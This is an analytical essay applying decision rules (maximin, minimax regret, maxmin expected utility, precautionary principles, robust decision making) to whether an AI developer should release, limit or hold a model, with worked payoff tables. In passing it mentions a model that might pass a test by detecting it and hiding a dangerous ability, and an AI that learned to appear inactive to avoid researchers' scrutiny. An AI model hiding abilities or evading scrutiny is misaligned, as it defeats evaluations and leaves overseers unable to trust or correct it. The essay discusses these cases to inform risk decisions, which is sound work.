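Suppose the evidence leaves open any value of *q* from 0.1% to 10%, a range that includes the break-even point. One response is to pick a single figure from the range. Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that people don't always do this, using a well-known example. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red from urn A than on red from urn B, and would also rather bet on black from urn A than on black from urn B. No single probability can explain both choices, because the first implies that the chance of red from urn B is below one half, the second implies the same for black, and the two chances have to add up to one.

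Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the pattern by supposing that people consider a set of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by the least favourable one. Their rule, *maxmin expected utility*, is

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in C}\ \sum_{s}P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where *C* is the set. If *C* contains only one probability assignment, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If *C* contains every possible assignment, the rule is maximin, because one of those assignments makes the worst state certain.

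The rule's main assumption, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call uncertainty aversion, is that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. People like to hedge, and mixing lets them do so. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B has exactly a one-in-two chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours in the urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who satisfies this assumption and a few other familiar conditions chooses as if by maxmin expected utility over some set of probabilities. Their proof doesn't show which set a developer ought to use. Manski argues, for decision-making generally, that the range of possibilities should come from the available data combined with credible assumptions.

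With moderate hazard at 0.09 and *q* anywhere from 0.001 to 0.10, every option has its lowest expected utility at *q* = 0.10. At that value, the expected utility is −23.5 for release, 39.5 for limited release and −2 for holding, so the rule selects limited release. The lower end of the range does not affect this choice, but if new evidence reduced the upper end from 0.10 to 0.03, the rule would select release.

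| Rule | Release | Limited release | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −1,000 | −100 | −20 | Hold |
| Equal probabilities (average) | −317 | −10 | −6.7 | Hold |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.75 | −175 | 20 | −5 | Limited release |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 980 | 80 | 100 | Limited release |
| Expected utility, *q* = 0.01 | 75.5 | 53.9 | −0.2 | Release |
| Maxmin expected utility | −23.5 | 39.5 | −2 | Limited release |

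### What the worst case leaves out

In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared decision rules that need no probabilities by checking which reasonable-looking requirements each one satisfies. Each rule breaks at least one requirement.

Maximin breaks the requirement that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change which option is chosen. Suppose a government promises compensation worth 1,000 if the severe hazard turns out to be real, whatever the developer did. The payoffs in that state become 0, 900 and 980. The lowest payoff is now 10 for limited release and 0 for holding, so maximin switches from holding to limited release, even though the compensation gives no reason to prefer one option over another.

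The rule also ignores everything except the worst payoff. If the benefit of releasing a safe model rose from 100 to a million, maximin would still favour holding. It would also favour holding if the worst payoff for limited release improved from −100 to −21, even though the developer would give up 60 points in the safe state to avoid losing one extra point in the severe state. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that this focus on the worst payoff doesn't always follow from Milnor's requirements. When every payoff in one state is lower than every payoff in the others, a rule can meet the requirements while ignoring that state.

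*Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) examines another of Savage's objections, that someone who follows the worst-case rule may ignore even extensive information. This happens in the release table. Suppose a test detects the severe hazard 99% of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. The developer could make a limited release if the test is clear and hold the model if it isn't. In the severe state, this plan has an average payoff of 0.99 × (−20) + 0.01 × (−100) = −20.8. Holding the model regardless of the result gives −20. Maximin therefore favours ignoring the test, and would favour ignoring any test that could miss the hazard, however accurate it was.

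The same test is useful under minimax regret. Choosing limited release after a clear result and holding the system back after an alarm gives a largest regret of 43, compared with 80 for limited release without the test. The statistician Giovanni Parmigiani has since argued that minimax regret can also lead people to ignore information, so its advantage here doesn't hold in every problem.

Defenders of maximin can reply that the worst case deserves this much attention when someone is trying to bring it about. Criminals look for the weakest safeguard, so a filter's average performance is a poor guide to how well it will stop them. This is a good argument for maximin when a developer is choosing between filters, but a weaker one for the release decision in the table, because no adversary chooses whether the model has a hidden ability. There are also ethical and legal arguments for worst-case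 reasoning, which apply mainly when the harm would be catastrophic and the precaution requires little sacrifice.

### Ignorance and the number of states

Hurwicz's rule considers only an option's best and worst outcomes, not how many states lead to each. An option that paid 100 in nine of ten states and −20 in the other would score the same as one that paid 100 in one state and −20 in nine.

Hurwicz showed, in work later refined with the economist Kenneth Arrow, that this follows from some conditions that look harmless. One is that the labels on the states shouldn't matter. Another is that merging two states shouldn't matter if each option being compared pays the same in both. Suppose one option pays 0, 0 and 100 in three states, and a second pays 0, 100 and 100. Since labels don't matter, the second is as good as an option that pays 100, 100 and 0. Each option now pays the same in the first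 two states, so we can merge them. One option then pays 0 and 100 and the other pays 100 and 0, which differ only in their labels. The two original options must therefore be equally good, although the second is never worse and pays 100 more in one state. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* points out that Hurwicz's conditions therefore contradict the principle that an option that is never worse and sometimes better is preferable.

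Defenders can answer that anyone who prefers the second option because it has a good outcome in more states is assuming that two states are more likely than one. Someone who is completely ignorant of the probabilities has no grounds for that assumption.

Giving the states equal probabilities has the opposite problem, because the answer depends on how finely the decision-maker divides them. Suppose the developer splits "safe" into two states, one in which the model lacks dangerous abilities and one in which it has them but the safeguards hold. The payoffs are the same in both. The average for limited release rises to 7.5 and the average for holding is −5, so the rule switches to limited release. With 25 safe states, release would have the highest average. A developer could therefore reach any of the three decisions by rewriting the list, without learning anything about the model. The usual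 defence is that the rule applies only when the states seem equally likely, but judging that requires some knowledge of the probabilities.

### How the menu changes regret

Minimax regret breaks the requirement that adding an option nobody chooses should leave the ranking of the others alone. Suppose the developer considers a fourth option, an emergency programme that withholds the model and spends heavily on defences against the rival's version. It pays −300 if the model is safe, −300 if the hazard is moderate and 50 if it is severe. The best payoff in the severe state is now 50 instead of −20, so every other option has 70 more regret there:

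| Option | Safe | Moderate hazard | Severe hidden hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 60 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Limited release | 40 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Hold | 100 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Emergency programme | 400 | 310 | 0 | 400 |

The rule rejects the emergency programme, but now favours holding over limited release.

Removing an option can have the same effect. If a regulator bans full release, the best payoff in the safe state of the original table falls from 100 to 60. Holding then has a largest regret of 60, while limited release still has 80, so holding ranks first. Limited release originally ranked first only because full release, the lowest-ranked option, was available.

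The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious flaw. Comparing the options two at a time avoids the flaw but can lead to a circle in which the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

A defender can say that the emergency programme changes the problem because the developer could have gained 50 in the severe state, which leaves limited release further short of what was possible. Manski describes regret as a measure of how much a decision suffers from not knowing the true state, and on that view the best available payoff is the right standard. This makes sense of the switch when the added option is real. It helps a board less when its staff draw up the options, because an adviser who wants the model held can add an expensive programme that nobody intends to carry out.

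Manski also argues in favour of the rule because it encourages diversification. Suppose treatment A saves between 40% and 70% of patients, and treatment B saves between 30% and 90%. A doctor who has to give everyone the same treatment risks losing up to 50 percentage points by choosing A and up to 40 by choosing B. A doctor who can divide the patients minimises the largest regret by giving B to 5/9 of them, which limits the possible loss to about 22 points. A doctor following maximin would give everyone A. A developer unsure which of two safeguards works better could divide its users in the same way. Restricting a dangerous model to half of its possible users is less useful, because much more than half of the risk may remain if that half includes even one capable attacker.

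### When new evidence reverses a plan

Maxmin expected utility avoids some of these problems. It doesn't depend on unchosen options, and it lets a developer use whatever it knows about the probabilities. Its main difficulty is handling new evidence.

Suppose the developer is confident that the chance of severe hazard is 2% and the chance of moderate hazard is 9%. Release has an expected utility of 64.5 and limited release has 52.3, so the developer plans to release. It first runs a new test, which the model is equally likely to pass or fail. Nobody knows what either result means, since a model might pass because it lacks the dangerous ability or because it detects the test and hides the ability. The whole 2% chance of severe hazard could fall in the cases where the model passes or in the cases where it fails.

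The chance of severe hazard is therefore anywhere from 0 to 4%, whether the model passes or fails. The test gives no information about the moderate hazard. At 4%, release has an expected utility of 42.5 and limited release has 49.1. So the rule favours limited release after either result, although it favoured release before the test. The developer can foresee this switch and calculates beforehand that it will lose 12.2 points as a result, so it should be willing to give up as much as 12.2 points to avoid seeing the result of the test.

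The trouble comes from updating each probability assignment in the set separately. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) notes that agents who do this can fail to learn properly. It proposes giving each assignment a weight, which falls when the assignment predicts the evidence badly. This helps when the evidence favours some assignments over others, but not with the test above, because the model had the same one-in-two chance of passing under every theory about the test's meaning.

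Another solution is for the developer to choose a complete plan before testing and stick to it. Before testing, the plan "release whatever the result" is worth 64.5, regardless of how the test relates to the hazard. But the developer then has to release the model when its own rule favours limiting access. A defender of the rule could also accept the reversal, because an ambiguous result leaves the developer less sure about this particular model. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it doesn't explain why anyone should accept a loss to avoid seeing it.

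Some researchers defend agents that don't learn in certain settings. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests AI agents that apply a worst-case rule to sets of probabilities. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Before every turn, something that may be an adversary resets each machine's chance of paying out. The agent doesn't move towards a machine that has been paying well, and the paper defends this as correct because an adversary could change the odds at any time. In the worst case, the agent has less regret than a conventional learning agent. In a separate experiment with random rewards, the worst-case agent does learn.

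For a release decision, this supports giving little weight to a record of blocked attacks, since attackers adapt. A record of how often a model makes ordinary mistakes is much more likely to stay accurate after release, so this isn't a reason to ignore it.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The same table can justify any of the three options, depending on the rule. The payoffs matter just as much, as they did in the earlier release table. If the loss from releasing a model with a severe hidden hazard is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability of such a hazard falls from 3.3% to about 0.3%. Expected utility then favours limited release, even though the estimated probability is still 1%.

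Smaller changes can have the same effect. The figure of −20 for holding the model is a guess about what a rival will do. If it were zero, holding and limited release would tie under minimax regret, each with a largest regret of 100. If it were −150, maximin would favour limited release.

All of these rules take the list of states as given, but that list is also a choice. Manski states that standard decision theory leaves out possibilities the decision-maker hasn't thought of, which Carpenter and colleagues expect to be numerous for advanced AI. Maximin is especially sensitive to a missing worst case because it depends entirely on the worst payoff of each option. Suppose someone points out a fourth state, in which criminals exploit software flaws that the model would have helped defenders to repair. The payoffs in that state are −50 for release, −30 for limited release and −400 for holding.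 The worst payoff for holding is now −400, so maximin switches to limited release.

Once the developer has fixed all this, the evidence may have little effect on the decision. Under maximin, a test result matters only if it rules out the severe hazard completely, and even then the rule favours limited release. Under expected utility with the original payoffs, a test that raises the probability of severe hazard from 1% to 3% does not change the decision.

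Decision theory has no neutral way to pick a decision rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* states that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". A developer can at least write down its options, the possible states of the world, its payoffs and its rule before it sees the test results, which makes it harder to pick a rule just because it gives the answer the developer wants. Some regulations already require companies to explain why they went ahead with a release. But Ziosi and colleagues list the consistent use of criteria for accepting risk as an open problem, and want different developers' decisions to be comparable. Until they are, when one company releases a model and another withholds a similar one, outsiders can't tell whether the companies had different evidence or just different rules and payoffs.

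## Precautionary principles and when they justify holding a system back

A *precautionary principle* is any rule that allows or requires protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. Few people would apply maximin to every decision, and advocates of precaution usually reserve such worst-case reasoning for serious threats.

The precautionary principle took hold in West Germany in the 1970s, as part of the country's response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos. Proof that asbestos caused lung disease often came too late to prevent severe harm, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that the principle now has more than twenty definitions. They differ over how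 bad a threat must be, how much evidence of it is required and what people must then do, so they can lead to different release decisions.

### Four versions of the principle

Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the best-known *weak* version of the precautionary principle. A developer that accepts it can't defend a release merely on the grounds that nobody has proved the model dangerous, but can still release the model for other reasons, such as large benefits.

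The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial because everyone already complies with it. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the weak version as a limit on decision procedures that rules out any that lead to inaction whenever the numbers are missing. In many past cases, people have also cited missing proof as a reason not to regulate.

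The *strong* version requires precautions even if the link between cause and harm is unproven, and anyone who wants to go ahead must prove that it is safe. Scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on a well-known statement of it at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. Applied to AI, it forbids release until the developer has shown that the model is safe. A bill in Hawaii's legislature would have the state follow this version when it regulates AI. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* criticises the bill. The most demanding wording bans an activity until science shows that the damage *will not* occur. Kaivanto points out that this means 100% certainty, which is more than a criminal court requires. No general-purpose model could meet that standard, since even the example safety case from Buhl and colleagues allows up to a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year.

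A *catastrophic-harm* version of the precautionary principle applies only to possible disasters. Sunstein criticizes the strong version but supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. It calls for a large margin of safety, achieved by the cheapest means that work.

An *irreversible-harm* version of the precautionary principle gives special weight to damage that nobody can undo or fully compensate for. It therefore considers the form of a release as well as the model's abilities. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access later, although this does not reverse harm that has already happened. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot recall other people's copies.

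### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which almost everyone would accept maximin as a precautionary rule. Gardiner started from John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice but described it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner's version, the *Rawlsian core precautionary principle*, has three conditions:

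- **No reliable probabilities:** nobody can say with any confidence how likely the outcomes are.
- **Little to lose:** the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- **Unacceptable outcomes:** the options that maximin rejects could end in ways that nobody could accept.

A credibility test also excludes unrealistic threats. Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has good reason to give up the chance of an extra $50.

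*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. This is a reason to doubt that all precaution has one core, but Gardiner's conditions can still help to decide whether worst-case reasoning suits a particular release.

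An advanced AI release most plausibly meets the condition of having no reliable probabilities when the risk is loss of control, which has no historical record. But a developer may not need a reliable figure. In the payoff table used for the decision rules, a range that lies entirely above or below the 3.3% break-even point is enough to choose between release and limited release without maximin. The same model can therefore meet the condition for loss of control but not for fraud.

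The precautionary case for holding a system back requires that releasing it could lead to an unacceptable outcome. Human extinction or millions of deaths would clearly qualify. A wave of online fraud is less clear, because most victims recover. A developer that treated every serious harm as unacceptable could release almost nothing. The condition also assumes that holding the system back guarantees a tolerable outcome, but it guarantees very little if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

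One test for applying a precautionary principle is whether the threat is credible. The philosopher Hopster explains that this test has several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". People disagree about whether catastrophic risks from AI pass it. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language and AI, more than a third agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Opponents of a 2024 California safety bill said such scenarios had "no basis in reality".

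The bioethicist David Resnik proposes judging whether a threat is plausible by the scientific arguments for it, such as precedent, analogy and coherence with what is known. A threat can then be plausible even if it is very unlikely. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, objects that any sensible cut-off for plausibility is really a probability. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not, and nobody can set such limits without numbers. The objection is a good one for threats near the cut-off, but a board can still tell a threat with a demonstrated mechanism, such as a model that writes working exploits, from one that someone has only imagined.

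The hardest condition to meet is that holding the system back must sacrifice little. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income. In the payoff table, holding back a safe model gives up 100 points, which is not a small loss.

The best argument that the condition is met is that holding one model back doesn't mean giving up AI. Users keep the models they already have, so they lose only the improvement, and only while the delay lasts. A limited release reduces the loss further, because some people get the new model straight away. The condition is therefore easier to meet for a short delay or a limited release than for an indefinite hold. But a developer that expects its model to transform medicine would find it hard to claim that people lose little from even a short delay.

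The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. In his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so giving up even very large gains counts as losing little. This reading is hard to apply consistently. Kaivanto notes that treating a value as beyond all trade-offs breaks the *continuity* axiom of decision theory, which implies that a large enough gain can justify a small enough chance of a terrible outcome. People accept small chances of death whenever they drive to work. If no gain could outweigh a credible chance of catastrophe, a developer could never release a model that carried even a small one.

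### Four objections to worst-case precaution

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing, starting with the weakest.

The first objection is that Gardiner's argument is trivial, because everyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe without needing a principle to justify it. Sunstein grants that real precautions rarely cost so little, so the important question is whether to follow maximin when that means giving up a lot. Gardiner's partial answer is that the argument over climate policy is about whether the conditions hold. People who disagree about releasing an AI model can also use the conditions to tell whether they disagree about the threat or about the value of what they would give up.

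The second objection, which economists raised against Rawls in the 1970s, is that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, while the other is certain to turn out badly. Maximin could favour the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example specifies the probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases where they are unknown.

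The same reply works against an example from Phillips-Robins. A regulator is considering a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. Maximin would reject the drug, but Gardiner's principle would not apply, because the regulator has a probability for the defect. The objection is stronger when the regulator has only a range of probabilities. If the chance of disaster is somewhere between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin still ignores how small it is.

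The third objection is that uncertainty without probabilities doesn't exist. The economist Milton Friedman held this view for the Bayesian reason given earlier, that people's choices imply probabilities. Sunstein answers that the choices two pet Labradors make about cars and strangers imply probabilities too, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the risks.

Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman and calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept for policymakers. If human biases distort the estimates, they will also distort a precautionary rule, so officials should try to improve the estimates. This is good advice where better estimates are possible, but it doesn't show that today's estimates are reliable enough to base a release decision on.

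Comparing expected costs and benefits also has a problem with extreme risks, as Phillips-Robins acknowledges. Under a *fat-tailed* distribution, extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, with common assumptions about risk aversion and a fat enough tail, the expected loss can be infinite, which implies that society should spend almost all its income on prevention. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss, but the result then depends heavily on the cap they pick. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to give a convincing argument in words alongside the numbers.

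The strongest objection, according to Sunstein, is that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually defend some range, such as 1% to 5%. Sunstein accepts this but adds that we are living with some exotic cases. For AI, analysts can produce ranges for some harms, although wide ones, as with the cybercrime models described earlier. Nobody has done the same for loss of control with comparable evidence.

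Sunstein's own proposal needs no probabilities. The decision-maker compares how much the more cautious option improves the worst case with how much it sacrifices. In the payoff table, moving from release to limited release improves the worst case by 900 points and lowers the best case by 40. Moving from limited release to holding improves the worst case by only 80 points and lowers the best case by another 60. This comparison supports limited release much more clearly than holding, although maximin favours holding.

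The proposal also avoids a problem with applying maximin everywhere. A society that paid to remove every conceivable catastrophe could run out of money before it dealt with harms that were 90% likely. But Sunstein's comparison works only if people can say how much worse one outcome is than another, and they often disagree about this when the outcomes involve AI.

### The worst case of holding back

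Sunstein's best-known criticism of the strong precautionary principle is that it leads to paralysis. If any possible harm to health or the environment calls for precaution, the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Phillips-Robins applies this criticism to AI, which might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity.

The economist Alan Randall replies that this objection applies only to a version of the principle that few people hold. Most precautionary principles apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Randall agrees that a precaution shouldn't increase the overall threat. This answers the charge of paralysis in general, but a developer still has to compare the dangers of releasing a particular model with those of holding it back.

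Suppose a model would help researchers develop a treatment that saves 20,000 lives a year. If holding the model back delays the treatment by six months, 10,000 people die who would have lived. That is ten times the smallest death toll that counts as a catastrophe in the example safety case from Buhl and colleagues. But promised benefits should pass the same credibility test as threats, so the developer should be able to explain why researchers need this model and could not do the work with an existing one. This is a better reply than the argument, made by some philosophers, that governments have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits. That argument would make these deaths count for less in a regulator's decision, but patients waiting for the treatment may not find it persuasive.

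If a less careful rival will release an equally dangerous model whatever the developer does, releasing and holding back may have the same worst case. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about pandemics, where policies can reduce the danger but none can rule out the worst outcome. The developer has to ask whether holding back would make a catastrophe less likely, which requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities. Two developers could each decide that holding back is pointless because the other will release, even if both would prefer that neither released.

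### If most surprises are unpleasant

One defence of precaution doesn't depend on maximin. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, consider a choice between an option whose consequences people understand well and one that depends heavily on things nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an assessment of the known risks underestimates how badly the less understood option is likely to turn out. Precaution then corrects this bias, which even someone with no special aversion to risk should want to do.

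People cannot list the possibilities they are unaware of, but they can learn from experience that such possibilities exist. A developer that has repeatedly discovered unexpected problems after earlier releases has evidence that its current list is also incomplete. Grant and Quiggin call this reasoning *historical induction* and propose two rules based on it. The strong form excludes any plan open to unpleasant surprises if a secure alternative exists. The modified form allows such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the damage.

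The original example is a project with a possible environmental hazard, but it can be adapted to AI with illustrative numbers. A developer believes that releasing a model is worth 80 on average. The developer doesn't know that half of all models like this one have a hidden hazard that makes releasing them worth −100. A test that costs 10 would reveal the hazard.

| Policy | No hidden hazard | Hidden hazard | Average |
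|---|---|---|---|
| Release on the known risks | 80 | −100 | −10 |
| Hold without testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then release if clear | 70 | −10 | 30 |

By its own calculation, the developer should release the model without a test, because the test seems to waste 10 points. It is unaware of a hazard that makes this policy lose 10 points on average. The strong form does better by holding the model, but it also rules out the test, since testing the model and then holding it is worse than holding it untested. Grant and Quiggin find this perverse. Their modified form allows the test and gives the best result.

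The modified form isn't always best. If only 5% of models had the hidden hazard, releasing without a test would be worth 71 on average and testing first would be worth 66. The developer can't tell which case it is in because it doesn't know what it is missing, so it has to rely on how often similar decisions have gone wrong.

The argument also depends on having a secure option, meaning one that isn't open to unpleasant surprises. Grant and Quiggin concede that without one, their principle might reject every option, as critics say. Holding a model back is secure if the developer understands what will happen without it. If the developer can't predict what rivals will release, or how attackers will use those models against unprepared defenders, holding back is open to unpleasant surprises too.

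### Assumptions about unlisted outcomes

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, turn this argument into an explicit assumption. Standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski give every state *s* a *degree of membership* μ(*s*) between 0 and 1 that measures how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to one. The two economists also include a *residual state* *r* for everything nobody has listed.

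No one knows the payoffs in the residual state, but a decision-maker may be willing to set limits on them. Let *e* be the option that looks better in the listed states and *f* the safer one. The assumption is that, in the residual state, the advantage of the safer option lies between two bounds:

$$\delta_l \le u(f,r)-u(e,r)\le \delta_u$$

For the precautionary principle, δ<sub>l</sub> is at least zero and δ<sub>u</sub> is fairly large. In other words, the safer option does no worse than the other in circumstances nobody foresaw, and may do much better. A decision-maker who adds up payoffs weighted by membership should choose the safer option if

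$$\mu(r)\,\delta_l \ \ge\ \sum_s \mu(s)\,[u(e,s)-u(f,s)]$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the less safe option in the listed states. In the payoff table, with memberships of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for the three listed states, release has an advantage of 21.6 points over limited release. Suppose the residual state has a membership of 0.05, and limited release would be better there by between 200 and 2,000 points. Multiplying by the membership gives limited release an advantage of between 10 and 100 points. Since 21.6 falls within that range, the two options have no definite ranking. If the lower bound were above 432 points instead of 200, limited release would be the right choice.

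Minimax regret, weighted in the same way, gives a definite answer. In the listed states, the largest weighted regret is 9 for release and 36 for limited release, so the rule favors release. Including the residual state raises the largest weighted regret for release to 100, and the rule switches to limited release. The switch depends on the upper bound, which is the size of the worst surprise the developer is willing to consider. Anyone who wants a model held back can therefore set a high enough bound, and no evidence about unlisted outcomes could show that it is too high.

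Dominitz and Manski leave maximin out of this part of their analysis because it works badly with weighted payoffs. If every payoff is positive, for instance, a state with zero membership has a weighted payoff of zero, so an impossible state becomes the worst case. Their defence of precaution is therefore separate from Gardiner's. They admit that people may find it hard to assign a number to the residual state, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers find the idea useful. Even without exact numbers, the formula shows that a supporter of precaution has to defend the claim that caution does at least as well as release when something unexpected happens.

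### Whether surprises from AI have been unpleasant

Nobody has kept a full record of surprises from AI, and the available lists are selective. Tokson gives examples of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, including one that learned to appear inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. These examples were collected to show that such conflicts happen, so we can't use them to estimate how often surprises are pleasant. Historical studies of ignored warnings, such as those about asbestos, have the same limitation. By contrast, Sunstein remarks that two once-standard examples of technologies that called for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

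Surprises about what a model can do may be good or bad. Skill at finding software flaws, such as Mythos Preview's, helps both attackers and defenders. Most surprises about safeguards are failures, because a developer that releases a model expects its filters and monitoring to work. Oversights in testing can lead to good or bad surprises, but those in Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview led to bad ones.

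The size of the surprises matters more than their number, because one catastrophe might outweigh a hundred useful discoveries, and one important medical discovery could outweigh many minor incidents. Grant and Quiggin's argument is therefore most convincing when a release depends on safeguards that nobody has tried under real attack and whose failure could cause great harm. It gives much less support to holding back a model whose dangerous abilities would be weak even without safeguards.

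### The legal argument over precaution for AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contend that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment, and that the warnings from AI experts are serious enough to meet its threshold of "serious or irreversible damage". They also argue that the right to life, which human rights treaties protect, requires states to act against threats to life as well as to refrain from killing.

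Several international rulings support parts of the precautionary principle. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life in a case about industrial hazards.

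However, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading, on which the principle permits states to regulate but doesn't oblige them to. This reading has firmer support. In a dispute over asbestos, WTO appeal judges accepted that a government may base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A state that restricted a dangerous AI model could use the same argument if another state challenged the restriction under trade law. Even if the principle did oblige states to regulate, they could choose which measures to take, so it wouldn't by itself require a company to hold back any particular model.

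Tokson defends maximin for AI as good policy, without claiming that a legal duty already exists. This defense is in some tension with Tokson's proposal to estimate the risk of extinction step by step. If the estimates are reliable, Gardiner's first condition fails and maximin loses its main justification. Tokson could reply that rough estimates are good enough to show that a threat is credible but not to decide policy. Maximin also leaves open how strict regulation should be. California's 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, and Tokson regarded it as only a small step.

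Critics think precaution gives too little weight to AI's benefits for people. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank in Washington, argued that policies aimed at hypothetical worst cases would slow innovation and the adoption of AI. It proposed an "innovation principle" under which speculative concerns shouldn't hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto describes this as a mirror image of the most demanding precautionary principle, since it sets the presumption in favor of release instead of against it.

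Kaivanto argues that weaker forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to account for the loss from each possible mistake. Suppose blocking a safe model causes a loss of 100, allowing a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000, and no test can tell them apart. If 5% of such models are dangerous, blocking them all has an expected loss of 95 and allowing them all has an expected loss of 50, so the regulator should allow them. If 20% are dangerous, the expected losses are 80 and 200, so the regulator should block them. Under Kaivanto's model, the regulator should wait and monitor when tests are informative and the two losses are closer in size. This approach sensibly includes forgone benefits, but it requires an estimate of how many models are dangerous. Without one, it can't replace Gardiner's principle.

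*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, traces the European Union's AI Act to the precautionary principle. The Act sorts AI applications by expected risk and regulates the riskiest most strictly. The report argues that this approach doesn't suit general-purpose language models, and that separate rules for specific uses would be better. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, adds that rules based on managing risk cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell considers some harm inevitable as society learns to use these systems, and so would put more effort into redress and insurance.

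Howell starts from the same fact as Grant and Quiggin, that assessments omit important outcomes, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Much of the difference depends on whether people can recover from the harm. Insurance can pay for fraud losses or a network outage, but it can't compensate the dead, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurers. Redress is therefore a reasonable answer to harms that society can absorb and repair, but the versions of the precautionary principle that deal with catastrophic and irreversible harm are meant to prevent harms that society can't.

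## Robustness: options that do acceptably well across many futures

A developer could look for a *robust option*, which does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. Maximin, by contrast, judges an option by its worst outcome. Policy analysts have developed ways to find robust options for problems like flood defence, water supply and climate policy, where forecasts are poor and mistakes are expensive.

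### Testing a decision instead of predicting the future

Robert Lempert and colleagues developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) at RAND around 2000. Analysts traditionally predict future conditions, find the best decision for those conditions, and then check how much the decision depends on the prediction. Lempert calls this "predict then act" and recommends the reverse, starting with a proposed decision and looking for futures in which it would go wrong. People who disagree about the future can still work together without first settling their disagreement. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) adds that relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep.

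The method has five steps:

1. The decision-makers set out their options, their goals and what they are unsure about, and analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The computer works out how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option meets its goals from those in which it fails.
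4. The decision-makers compare what each option gains in some futures with what it loses in others.
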